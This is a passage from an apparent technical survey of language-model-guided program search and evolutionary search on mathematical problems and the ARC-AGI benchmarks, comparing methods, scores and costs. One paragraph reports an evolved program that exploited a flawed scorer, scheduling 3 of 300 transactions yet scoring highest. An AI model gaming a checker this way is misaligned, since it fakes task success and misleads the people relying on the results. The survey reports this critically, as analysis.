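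Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Results got worse when the model received the same starting program every time instead of the best programs so far. Graphcore's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of the work, adds that results were also worse with only small models, that the system was less powerful when it could change only a single function, and that progress slowed when the search stopped improving its own prompts. The store, the loop and the model therefore all contribute. In FunSearch, however, larger models had brought no benefit, perhaps because they have little advantage in writing a function of 10 to 20 lines.

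By Sutton's standard this is progress over older genetic programming, in which people had to design mutations for each problem. But people still write the scoring function, and in FunSearch they also contributed one of the largest gains. The researchers read an evolved program for a problem related to cap sets, noticed a symmetry in it, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions. The lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension had risen from 2.2180 to 2.2184 with the search alone, and it reached 2.2202 with the restriction.

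### Evolved solutions on ARC

ARC tasks come with a coarse score, the share of demonstrations that a program gets right. With three demonstrations, this score can take only four values. Counting correct cells gives a finer score, but Greenblatt found that it can favour programs that do almost nothing.

In December 2024 Jeremy Berman, a software engineer, used the loop with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and up to 500 Python programs per task. His entry scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks, about 10 points more than Greenblatt's entry, which used 2,048 programs per task. Some of that improvement may come from the model, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet also beat GPT-4o on these tasks without search.

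In 2025 Berman replaced the Python programs with English instructions, because he found some rules hard to express in code. One model call writes the instructions, and other calls follow them on the demonstrations to check whether they produce the right grids. This check is less reliable than running Python, because a model can misapply correct instructions, while an interpreter runs a program exactly as written. The entry scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per task.

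Eric Pang kept the Python programs and added a library that grows from task to task. The search gives the model promising programs from earlier tasks, so the model doesn't start each new task from nothing. The idea comes from DreamCoder, but Pang's library holds whole programs instead of extracted fragments, and the search needs no trained guide. Pang's entry scored 77.1% at an estimated $2.56 per task, less than a third of the price of Berman's.

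Both 2025 entries used xAI's Grok 4, which scored 66.7% when it answered directly, so the searches added 10 to 13 points. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) surveys 82 approaches to ARC and names such refinement loops as a critical reason for success. But a survey can't separate the loop's effect from the model's, because the systems with the best loops also tend to use the newest models.

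### Retraining the model on what the search found

In all these searches the prompts improve but the model stays the same. SOAR instead alternates between searching and retraining the model. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) tested it on ARC-AGI-1 in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*. For each task, the model writes 3,000 Python programs and makes 3,000 attempts to improve the promising ones. It then trains on up to 50 programs and 50 successful improvements per task.

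Most tasks yield no correct program, so SOAR also learns from incorrect ones. It pairs the task's input grids with the grids the program actually produced, which creates a new task that the program solves correctly. The new task and the program together form a valid training example.

The table gives the share of the 400 public evaluation tasks that three Qwen models solved with two attempts per task. The results in every column are based on 6,000 programs per task.

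| Model size | Sampling only | Sampling and refinement | Retrained on its own programs | Retrained on five models' programs | After two more rounds on the evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 5.6% | 14.3% | 19.9% | 33.0% | 36.3% |
| 14 billion | 12.6% | 19.9% | 24.5% | 39.1% | 42.8% |
| 32 billion | 12.9% | 25.3% | 28.0% | 41.1% | 44.4% |

Devoting half of the programs to refinement added 7 to 12 points. Retraining a model on its own programs added another 3 to 6, and training on the programs of all five models in the experiment added 13 to 15 more. The pooled programs also came from more rounds of search, so the comparison isn't exact. But it suggests that much of a small model's improvement came from learning from other models, some many times its size. In the last two rounds, the models trained on programs they had written for the evaluation tasks, without seeing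 the answers. The combined programs of all five models then solved 52% of those tasks.

Pourcel and colleagues also plotted the score against the number of attempts. Without retraining, the 7-billion-parameter model's score levels off at about 5,200 attempts per task. One round of retraining raises the score well above that level, and later rounds raise it further by smaller amounts. Part of the limit comes from the weighted vote SOAR uses to choose its two answers. On average, the models had found a correct answer for another 9.5% of the training tasks, but SOAR did not choose it.

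The extra training takes little compute, since training on 100 programs uses about as much as generating 300, or 5% of a search with 6,000. Pourcel and colleagues also had the 7-billion-parameter model generate 12,600 programs per task without the extra training, which takes slightly more compute than one search, one round of training and a second search. The retrained model still did far better. But both were tested on the training tasks, and the retrained model had already learned from solutions to them, so the gain on new tasks is probably smaller.

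The full method also needs a much larger search than 6,000 programs per task. Over four rounds on 400 training tasks, five models wrote up to 48 million programs, equivalent to 120,000 for each evaluation task. As with the compute used to train contest models, this extra search is worthwhile only if the trained models solve many more tasks.

### Changing the search strategy

Most evolutionary searches use fixed rules to choose programs from the store. In *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites those rules when progress stalls. In a run of 100 iterations, EvoX checks every 10 iterations whether the best score has risen enough.

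One task was to write a filter for a noisy signal, scored on a combination of smoothness, accuracy and speed of response. EvoX began by picking earlier programs at random, then tried refining only the best one, which didn't help. Next it paired programs that were good at different things, such as a smooth filter with a fast one, which produced the largest increase in score during the run. It then switched to larger changes to the programs' structure, and finally to small adjustments. The final score was 34% higher than when programs were picked at random throughout.

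On 172 open-ended programming problems scored from 0 to 100, EvoX reached a median of 75.5, compared with 56.2 for the best of three other open systems. Each system ran for 100 iterations, but they may not have used equal compute. For most other tasks, Liu and colleagues report only three runs.

Three runs may be too few to rank such systems. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran EvoX and two other methods 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. On a task about sending data between cloud regions, EvoX ranked last by its expected score in a single run and first by its best score in 40 runs. The best run length also varied. On a task about placing language models on processors, EvoX did best with 32 runs of 60 iterations, so the remaining 140 iterations of each run wasted compute.

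### Evolution against plain sampling

None of this shows that evolution is better than drawing programs independently and keeping the best. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared the two methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system.

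Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. Sequential conditioned sampling, which shows the model earlier programs that ran successfully, chosen at random regardless of score, did so on six. Seeing earlier attempts may therefore account for much of the benefit of evolution, and careful selection for less of it. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so these counts are uncertain. The design of the loop can also matter. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports beating both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, another open system, on six of nine problems at matched budgets.

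Stating a problem well mattered more than any difference between the search methods. For one inequality, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods matched it. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three reached 0.3482. The improvement from this human reformulation was about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, likewise found that a good formulation could decide whether the search made progress or got stuck. Expert advice in the prompt also helps. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing of 26 circles in a square in all three runs with such advice, and in one of three without it.

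*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that evolutionary search used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens per program, while independent sampling used 4,000 to 6,000. Evolution used more because its prompt contains earlier programs and grows during a run. Giving both methods the same number of programs therefore gave evolution about six times the compute. The table shows how much of evolution's lead remained when both used the same number of tokens, across EvoX, OpenEvolve and a third method, AdaEvolve. The last column shows how much the best score from independent sampling rose in the final doubling of the number of samples.

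| Task | Lead of evolution at equal tokens | Gain from the last doubling of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 23 to 28% | 1.4% |
| Sending data between cloud regions | -1 to 5% | 3.6% |
| Circle packing | 1 to 4% | 0.0% |
| Scheduling database transactions | 2 to 4% | 0.4% |
| Placing language models on processors | 0% | 0.4% |

The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues attribute the large lead on this problem to a long path of improvements, along which editing a good program keeps producing better ones. On the other tasks, they consider a fresh sample almost as good for a fraction of the resources.

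A 4% lead over independent sampling is large for circle packing, where AlphaEvolve's new record was only 0.07% better than the old one. Independent sampling gained nothing from the last doubling of samples, so more samples would be unlikely to close the gap. The gap was smaller when Gideoni and colleagues tested a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Independent sampling reached 2.632, just short of the 2.634 that people had achieved before AlphaEvolve, while sequential sampling, which builds on earlier programs, reached 2.6359, above AlphaEvolve's 2.6358. Either method would suit someone who needs a good packing, but only sequential sampling would have set a record.

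Evolution also did better than prompting alone in a test on programs that divide the capacity of a mobile network. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) gave each method 64 programs per run. Evolution kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few programs. The comparison matched the number of programs, not tokens, but a larger budget might not have helped prompting much if its gains had already leveled off.

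### Letting the model run its own experiments

A score measures how good a program is but doesn't identify what is wrong with it. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language-model agent can investigate this by writing and running up to ten experiments before each submission. The agent works on the program in one long conversation. The researchers compared the system with a version without experiments and with OpenEvolve.

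One task was online bin packing, in which a program must place each item in a bin before it sees the next. In one run, the agent first generated 400 sequences of items and measured where the usual rule wasted space. No item was smaller than 20 units, so nothing could fill a gap of less than 20, and such gaps caused 58% of the waste. The agent wrote a rule that avoids these gaps and tuned it on sequences it had generated. This first submission cut the number of bins used on the hidden test from 6.55% to 5.39% above a theoretical minimum.

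The table gives the mean excess after five complete runs, with the cost per run in brackets. AgenticEvolve submitted 90 programs per run, with or without experiments, and OpenEvolve submitted up to 180.

| Language model | With experiments | Without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.4% ($1.08) | 5.5% ($0.42) | 5.7% ($3.06) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.5% ($4.48) | 6.3% ($0.56) | 5.5% ($0.69) |
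| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.7% ($3.69) | 6.0% ($0.34) | 6.1% ($1.10) |

Experiments greatly reduced the number of formal evaluations needed. Across two tasks and three models, AgenticEvolve matched OpenEvolve's final quality within 20 evaluations in five of six cases. That count excludes the experiments, which also run programs, so cost is a fairer measure, and the results at equal cost were mixed. AgenticEvolve beat OpenEvolve when using DeepSeek and Qwen, and roughly tied it when using GLM. It also beat the version without experiments on bin packing, but on a factory-scheduling task that version led at first because it made early progress at low cost.

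The advantage was larger when the system had to find the equation behind a set of measurements. Peng and colleagues ran each method once on 12 problems. With experiments, the system recovered 11 equations, apart from negligible extra terms, with 316 evaluations, at a cost of $6.54, while without them it recovered 6 with 3,988 evaluations, at a cost of $12.12. The agent had the same data as the evaluator and could score its candidates before submitting them. For one equation with an unknown frequency, the evaluator's fitting routine kept returning a wrong value, so the agent tried many frequencies and put the best one into the program.

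### Whether feedback changes the rate of return

Oved and colleagues' token counts provide the best evidence on this question. At the largest budget they could compare, sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still improving. So feedback had made the curve steeper at that point, even where evolution's lead was small. The comparison covered only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs, so the lead might have grown with a larger budget.

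But the gains from evolutionary search level off too. SOAR's search leveled off within 6,000 programs, and in *EvoX* every fixed strategy stalled early on the Heilbronn problem. The example with six improvements suggests that this happens because a loop quickly collects the improvements it can find one at a time, then reaches a point where several changes help only together. From there, its chances again fall exponentially with the number of changes. Starting new runs is a way to use more compute, but each run is an independent sample and needs a lot of it. At FunSearch's success rate of 4 in 140, a 50% chance of finding the 512-point cap set takes about 24 runs, and a 95% chance takes about 103. Feedback delays diminishing returns, and a better model or retraining can delay them further.

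If testing a program takes hours, a loop that needs hundreds of rounds is slow because each round has to wait for the results of earlier ones, whereas independent samples can all run at once. Gideoni and colleagues' simple methods took one to three hours per problem, and ShinkaEvolve took about ten. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving from FunSearch's scope because they saw no way to give a failed proof a useful score. By 2026 researchers were using evolutionary systems to look for proofs anyway, and Gideoni and colleagues note that a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at this.

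A flawed score does more damage when a search builds on its high-scoring programs than when it samples programs independently. On the transaction-scheduling task, AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, but the scorer accepted it, so it appeared to be five times as good as the best independent sample. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same trick. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, AdaEvolve's lead fell to 2%.

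## 2025 to 2026: program search and direct prediction on ARC-AGI-2

Evolutionary search suits problems whose answer is a program or the output of one. An ARC answer is a grid, so a model can also predict it directly without writing a program, as the o3 preview did on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, allows a better comparison of the two approaches because its designers left out tasks that a simple search could solve, and because ARC Prize publishes the scores and costs of leading systems on tasks that are not public.

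### Longer rules and lower scores

The 2020 contest had shown that ARC-AGI-1 was vulnerable to brute force. According to *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026), the designers of ARC-AGI-2 removed every puzzle that brute force could solve, calibrated the difficulty on people, and usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle.

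*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* lists four properties that the designers of ARC-AGI-2 wanted: rules that interact, steps that depend on the results of earlier steps, rules that apply only where the grid contains a certain cue, and symbols whose meaning the task defines. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a task that has most of these. Boundaries divide the grid into rooms, and some rooms contain a T-shaped arrow that points to a neighbouring room. The solver has to work out which room each arrow points to and repaint that room, usually in the colour at the middle of the arrow's bar.

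Vahdati and colleagues say the average solution takes 1.3 steps in ARC-AGI-1 and 2.7 in ARC-AGI-2, but they give no source. If that is right, an exhaustive search over the 2020 winner's 142 transformations has to try about a thousand times as many chains in ARC-AGI-2 as in ARC-AGI-1.

Searches guided by a language model also scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. Berman's method, which evolves instructions in English, fell from 79.6% to 29.4%, and Pang's, which evolves Python programs, fell from 77.1% to 26.0%, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*. Vahdati and colleagues found that scores fell by a factor of two to three for program searches, neural networks and mixtures of the two. They took this as evidence of a fundamental limit on how well current systems combine steps.

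But the strongest systems in the same survey dropped much less. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think went from 96.0% to 84.6%. A simple calculation can account for both patterns. Suppose that an ARC-AGI-2 task is like *k* ARC-AGI-1 tasks in a row, and that a system fails if it gets any of them wrong. Then

score on version 2 = (score on version 1)^k

| System | Method | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
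| Berman | program search | 79.6% | 29.4% | 5.4 |
| Pang | program search | 77.1% | 26.0% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | direct prediction | 90.5% | 54.2% | 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | direct prediction | 93.0% | 68.8% | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | direct prediction | 96.0% | 84.6% | 4.1 |
| Land | both | 94.5% | 72.9% | 5.6 |

The values of *k* lie between about four and six, with no clear difference between systems that write programs and systems that don't, so the drop is little evidence about programs in particular. It does show how much reliability matters when steps accumulate. If *k* is 5, a system that scores 80% on version 1 falls to 33% on version 2, while one that scores 96% falls only to 82%. Long programs are hard for a guided search for the same reason.

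The calculation is crude, and *k* is lower for some weaker systems, such as a small neural network whose score fell from 40.3% to 5% (*k* = 3.3). *k* also reflects more than the number of steps. By Vahdati and colleagues' figures, solutions became about twice as long, which by itself would have left Berman's method at 62%. The individual steps must also have become harder, and the grids are larger. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports a median input of 361 cells in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks, compared with 100 in its training tasks, most of which come from version 1.

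### One model trained both ways

Rival systems use different models, training data and budgets, so it is hard to tell whether writing a program helps. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) removed those differences in an experiment on ARC-AGI-1 by training two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 100,000 invented tasks. One copy learned to write a Python program, and the other learned to output the test grid directly.

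To get these tasks, the researchers wrote 100 programs by hand, each of which solved an ARC training task and could produce new input grids for it. A language model then recombined ideas from these programs into thousands of new ones, which the researchers ran to produce the grids. The copy that predicted grids therefore also learned from programs, although it never saw their code.

The table gives the share of the 400 public evaluation tasks that each method solved with two tries. For the results in the last column, a stronger language model wrote the descriptions of the invented tasks.

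| Method | Cheaper training tasks | Better training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Write programs, 2,048 samples | 11.1% | 18.8% |
| Predict the grid | 13.5% | 15.3% |
| Programs first, prediction if none fits | 19.5% | 26.5% |

The two copies were about equally good but solved different tasks. The combination can solve only tasks that at least one copy solves, so with the better training tasks, both copies solved at most 7.5% of the tasks (18.8 + 15.3 - 26.5, before rounding). The grid predictor therefore solved no more than about 40% of the tasks that the program writer solved. The split stayed much the same when the researchers repeated the training with different random starting points, so it wasn't luck. Programs did better at exact calculation and at combining several concepts, while direct prediction did better on fuzzier visual patterns.

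The program writer could also use more compute to sample programs and run each one on the demonstrations until one fit. Its solve rate rose almost steadily with the number of samples, though about 9% of the samples that fit the demonstrations gave a wrong answer on the test grid. A directly predicted grid can't be checked this way, because the demonstrations don't include the test output.

Adding more handwritten programs soon stopped improving the results, but adding more invented tasks continued to help. Sutton would hope for this pattern, in which people supply a modest amount of knowledge at the start and further gains come from compute.

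### Twenty-nine attempts at each puzzle

If programs are better at combining concepts, they should have an advantage on ARC-AGI-2. Land's solver provides a test because it uses both programs and direct prediction on the same tasks. It makes up to 29 attempts at each test grid. In 11 of them, a model writes Python. In the others, a model reasons and outputs the answer directly, 8 times from the grids as text and 10 times from a picture of them. GPT-5.2 makes 21 of the attempts, and Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 make the rest.

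If the first 8 attempts agree, the solver stops. Otherwise GPT-5.2 reads all the attempts together, including their reasoning, and proposes two answers. It does this three times, and the solver submits the two answers with the most support.

The public evaluation set has 167 test grids, and 130 of them received all 29 attempts. Land counts how often one kind of attempt succeeded where another failed. Those counts imply the following totals.

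| Kind of attempt | Attempts | Grids with a correct answer, out of 130 | Grids no other kind solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 11 | 95 | 7 |
| Direct, from a picture | 10 | 88 | 6 |
| Direct, from text | 8 | 84 | 2 |
| All together | 29 | 108 | |

Programs did best, but they also had the most attempts, and in most of those the model could run its code and revise it after seeing the result. Without programs, the solver would still have had a correct answer for 101 of the 108 grids.

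The overlap is much larger than in the experiment with the two Llama copies. Programs solved 77 of the 84 grids that the text attempts solved. A stronger model that understands a rule can usually express it in either form. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* gives more direct evidence of this. The researchers asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, to write programs for training tasks it had already solved by reasoning. The programs passed their check for 832 of 929 test inputs.

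One form still does much better on some puzzles. One puzzle requires tracing the edge of a structure, which is easy to write as a loop. Programs solved its two test grids in 9 of 22 attempts, while direct prediction failed in all 36. In another puzzle, the rule is to find a small region and magnify it. Seven of the ten attempts that worked from a picture got this right, compared with one of eight from text and none of the eleven programs.

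For 17 test grids, the solver had a correct answer but chose others. These failures show that checking programs against the demonstrations can fail to rule out wrong ones. In one task, water flows downwards in every demonstration, but a test grid adds walls that block it. A program that ignores walls still reproduces all the demonstrations, and sampling more programs like it only makes the wrong answer look more popular. Most of the 29 attempts ignored the walls, as did the answers the solver finally selected.

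Reading the reasoning helped in other cases, and the solver got 7 more grids right than a majority vote would have. On one of them, 12 attempts agreed on one wrong answer and 8 on another, and the solver picked the only attempt that was right. On one test grid in the task with the rooms and arrows, all 29 attempts were wrong, but different attempts had different parts of the rule right, and the solver assembled a correct answer.

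Land also found that repeated refinement made the attempts too similar and lowered the score. This conflicts with the success of Berman's and Pang's methods, and with ARC Prize's description of 2025 as the "Year of the Refinement Loop". Refinement may help only when there is a visible error to correct, such as a program failing a demonstration. If an attempt fits every demonstration but misreads the test grid, the loop has no such error to work from, and an independent attempt may have a better chance of finding the correct interpretation.

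### How much search added to the models

Land's solver scored 72.9% on the semi-private tasks and 76.1% on the public ones. ARC Prize ran it in a privacy mode of OpenAI's service that switches off tools, so GPT-5.2 could not test and revise its programs. That may explain part of the difference, but Land had also tuned the solver on the public tasks.

The next table compares this result with other semi-private scores up to February 2026. The last two scores come from Vahdati and colleagues, and the rest from Land.

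| System | Method | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | direct prediction | 37.6% | $2.40 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | direct prediction | 43.3% | $1.39 |
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | direct prediction | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | direct prediction | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Poetiq | Gemini 3 Pro revising programs | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| Land | 29 attempts, both methods | 72.9% | $38.99 |
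| Claude Opus 4.6 | direct prediction | 68.8% | $3.64 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | direct prediction, long reasoning | 84.6% | $13.62 |

GPT-5.2 made most of Land's attempts and all of the final choices, so its score alone is the baseline. The search added 20 points for about 20 times the price, or 4.6 points per doubling. That is more than Greenblatt's 3 points per doubling on easier puzzles. Land's price is inflated because many calls to OpenAI's service failed and the solver had to repeat them. The public run cost $19.69 per task, and at that price the gain would be about 6 points per doubling.

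Longer reasoning gave a much better return at first. GPT-5.2 gained 9.6 points for 37% more money when it went from high to the highest effort. GPT-5.2 Pro then cost eight times as much and scored only 1.3 points more. Searching over many attempts was worth its price mainly because it still raised scores after longer reasoning by a single model had stopped adding much.

Land submitted the solver in mid-December 2025, and its advantage was short-lived. By the end of February, Opus 4.6 had come within about 4 points of its score for less than a tenth of the price, and Gemini 3 Deep Think had beaten it for about a third of the price. Land had expected something like this. The same search would probably score higher with newer models, but its lead over the best model it uses should shrink as that model solves more tasks.

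Two companies have announced high scores for searches that write code. Imbue reports 95.1% at $8.71 per task for its code evolution, and Symbolica reports 85.28% at $6.94 per task for its Agentica system. The table omits these figures because they are self-reported. A single model scores 84.6%, so judging how much search contributed also requires the same model's score without search.

ARC Prize's human panel together solved every task, at a cost of $17 per task, but the average participant solved about 60%, according to Vahdati and colleagues. By early 2026, the best systems were therefore already more accurate than a typical person and cost no more.

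### Searches with no model in the loop

All of these systems run a large language model on every attempt. AlexNot, the solver that Case and Danger released in December 2026, has no neural network. It uses evolutionary search, guided by handwritten pattern-matchers for basic concepts, to find programs that compress the demonstrations well, much as in Solomonoff's theory. AlexNot keeps many competing programs instead of only the best one, so it can compare several possible answers.

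AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks with 30 seconds of processor time each, at $0.000035 per task. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort solves roughly four times the share of tasks and costs about 54,000 times as much. AlexNot's result is respectable for a search on an ordinary processor, since the benchmark's designers had tried to remove everything that brute force could solve. The result also depends on people having written the right pattern-matchers.

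Case and Danger call AlexNot's score on the public tasks comparable to those of the top three entries in the 2025 contest, which ranged from 12.64% to 24.03%. But anyone can study the public tasks, and the contest used private ones. The brute-force program that won in 2020 did much worse on private tasks than on public ones, and AlexNot may too.

On the contest hardware, AlexNot finishes all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes, which leaves nearly all of the twelve-hour limit for another solver. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the 2025 winner, which predicts grids directly, and the combination scored 31.53%. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, four runs of NVARC's released model without AlexNot averaged 28.96%, and the best reached 29.86%. AlexNot therefore seems to have added 2 or 3 points, although one combined score is weak evidence.

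Five minutes is less than 1% of the time available, so AlexNot could in principle search 144 times as long. We can't tell from its score at 30 seconds per task how much the score would rise. A blind search over 20 operations could reach programs about 1.7 steps longer with 144 times the compute. A guided search should get further, but only on tasks whose rules its language can express.

*Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2*, from September 2026, describes a method that calls a language model once and then runs a genetic search over 41 hand-made operations. After the first call, each further candidate takes only ordinary processor time, so the search can try far more programs than one that uses a model for every change. But it can't use the model to diagnose failed programs, and it still has the limits of a hand-built language.

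### The 2026 contest

The ARC Prize contest fixes compute, so it tests how much a method can do within a small budget. A solver runs without internet access on four modest Nvidia GPUs for at most twelve hours. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* puts the budget at $50 for 120 tasks, or about $0.42 per task. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the 2026 grand prize target was 85% on the private tasks.

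Chollet and colleagues report that NVARC won in 2025 with 24.03%, at $0.20 per task. In 2026 four teams passed 85%. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, according to Faisal.

NVARC shows what direct prediction looks like under these limits. For each task, it takes a model with 4 billion parameters and works through four steps:

1. It trains the model further on 128 altered copies of the demonstrations, which it makes by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids.
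2. It shows the model 16 altered views of the test input.
3. For each view, it keeps every output grid that the model gives a probability above 0.2.
4. It ranks the grids by how often they turned up and how probable the model finds them in eight new views, and submits the best two.

This is also a search, but a very small one. In each view, at most four grids can have a probability above 0.2, so 16 views yield at most 64 candidates. Agreement between the views partly substitutes for a checker, because a correct answer should usually remain the best one when the whole task is reflected or recoloured. Most of the computation goes into training on each task, which took between 193 and 870 seconds in the runs that *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes.

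The same paper also tested reasoning models under the contest's limits, which don't allow sampling thousands of programs as Greenblatt did. Qwen3.8-27B can generate about 21 million tokens in twelve hours on the contest's GPUs, or some 62,000 per test grid. At Greenblatt's average of 600 tokens per response, that would be enough for about a hundred programs per grid.

The researchers instead used the tokens for one long attempt at each grid. More reasoning greatly improves this model's score. In ARC Prize's tests, which had no time limit, it scored 1.5% with reasoning switched off, 22.8% at low effort and 42.4% at the highest effort, which cost $0.45 per task.

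The model also needs enough tokens to finish its reasoning. On the public tasks, with 64,000 tokens per attempt, it reached the limit in 168 of 344 attempts and had to answer at once. Only 14 of those answers were right, compared with 109 of the 176 it gave after finishing. But when the limit was raised to 88,000 tokens for every grid, the solver scored just 18.89% on the contest hardware because it ran out of time and left many grids unanswered. More compute per attempt helped only when it left enough for the other tasks.

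Programs play a secondary role in this solver. After each answer, the model writes a Python program for the rule it found. If the program reproduces the demonstrations, the solver can use the program's output as the second of the two answers that ARC allows. These second answers were rarely wrong.

| Solver on the contest hardware | Score on semi-private tasks |
|---|---|
| NVARC's released model, average of four runs | 28.96% |
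| The same model with further training and better scheduling, average of five runs | 33.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, early version | 26.81% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with further training, program checks and better scheduling | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a tool that checks programs | 56.67% |

Most of Qwen3.8-27B's improvement came from how the solver used the model rather than from the further training. The total of 44.03% includes the benefit of giving every grid a long first attempt, so it doesn't measure the benefit of the programs alone. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a larger model that uses only 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters for each token. The researchers removed some of its less useful parts to free memory for running attempts in parallel.

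*ARCANA* (2026) reports 32.5% under the same limits for a 48-million-parameter system that writes and revises programs. The system makes 3.7 revisions on average, and removing the training on each task lowers its score by 7.5 points. The paper's comparisons with other systems need some caution, because it describes NVARC as based on a different language model from the one NVARC released. According to Faisal, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. Both scores are higher than the winning score of 2025, so progress on these tasks doesn't require very large models.

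*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* also contains a good test of built-in knowledge. The paper introduces a language for grid transformations and uses a computer search to find 12,000 rules in it that all behave differently. One rule takes the three topmost objects, lines up their top right corners and keeps the cells that all three cover. The paper then uses these rules to generate 95,993 practice tasks for NVARC's model.

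The practice tasks didn't help. A model trained on them together with 1,920 real ARC tasks scored 28.61%, while 22 runs with the real tasks alone averaged 31.72%. Every rule behind the practice tasks applied its steps in a fixed order, and none could make an output larger than its input or depend on a condition the way many ARC-AGI-2 rules do. NVARC's original training data was also about 90% synthetic, but a language model had written its puzzles and their code. Likewise, the 100,000 tasks used to train the two Llama copies came from programs that a language model had recombined. Much of the success of direct prediction on ARC thus comes from programs that developers run while preparing the training data instead of during the test. Programs invented by a language model worked better for this than programs in a hand-designed language.

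Faisal attributes the 2026 results to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. That description is too broad to show whether the four teams above 85% searched for programs, predicted grids or did both, and no solver in the table comes close to 91.25%. The result is therefore not yet evidence for either method.

It is clearer evidence about price. Chen's system had a budget of about $0.42 per task and outscored Gemini 3 Deep Think, which had cost $13.62 per task ten months earlier. The two were tested on different hidden tasks, though ARC Prize calibrated the sets to be equally hard. The contest budget also excludes computation done before the solver starts, so a team can train as much as it likes beforehand to shorten the final search.

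## 2026: writing programs that model unfamiliar games

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle gives the solver all its evidence at the start, as demonstrations. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, has no demonstrations. Each task is a small turn-based game with several levels, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions.

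Hidden games with unknown rules test generality more strictly than the earlier versions did. The winner of the 2020 contest could study hundreds of puzzles and write 142 transformations to suit them. A designer can do little of that for hidden games, and a program search has no specification to work from until the player has collected some evidence.

To score well, a player must also gather evidence in few actions. The official score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions a player used on each completed level with a baseline from people new to the game. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the baseline. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?*, reports a score of 4.76%, or 1/21, for a run that finished only the first level of a six-level game. This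 suggests that later levels count for more, with weights of 1 through 6, which add up to 21.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The baselines for the 183 levels of the 25 public games total 17,135 actions, or about 94 per level. Blind search in the game itself is impractical because even with only four possible actions, there are over a trillion sequences of 20 moves, and every move counts against the score.

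### How Schema plays a game

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes Schema, a harness, meaning the software around a language model that supplies its input and carries out its actions. Schema has the model write the rules of each game as a program.

An invented game, simpler than the real ones, illustrates the procedure. Its grid contains a blue square four cells wide, some grey walls, a white cross, a small L-shaped pattern in one corner, and a door with the same pattern in a different orientation. The player has four actions.

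1. The model decides what the grid contains and turns it into variables, such as the position of the blue square and the orientation of the L.
2. It tries the actions and writes a program that predicts the next state. Action 1, for example, moves the blue square up by four cells unless a wall is in the way.
3. The harness tests the program against everything that has happened so far. On the ninth move the square crossed the white cross and the L turned, which the program did not predict.
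4. The model adds a rule that the cross turns the L by 90 degrees, and tests the program again.
5. The model guesses that the door opens when the two patterns match. It looks for a way to achieve this inside the program, then plays the moves in the real game. If the result differs from the prediction, it revises the program again.

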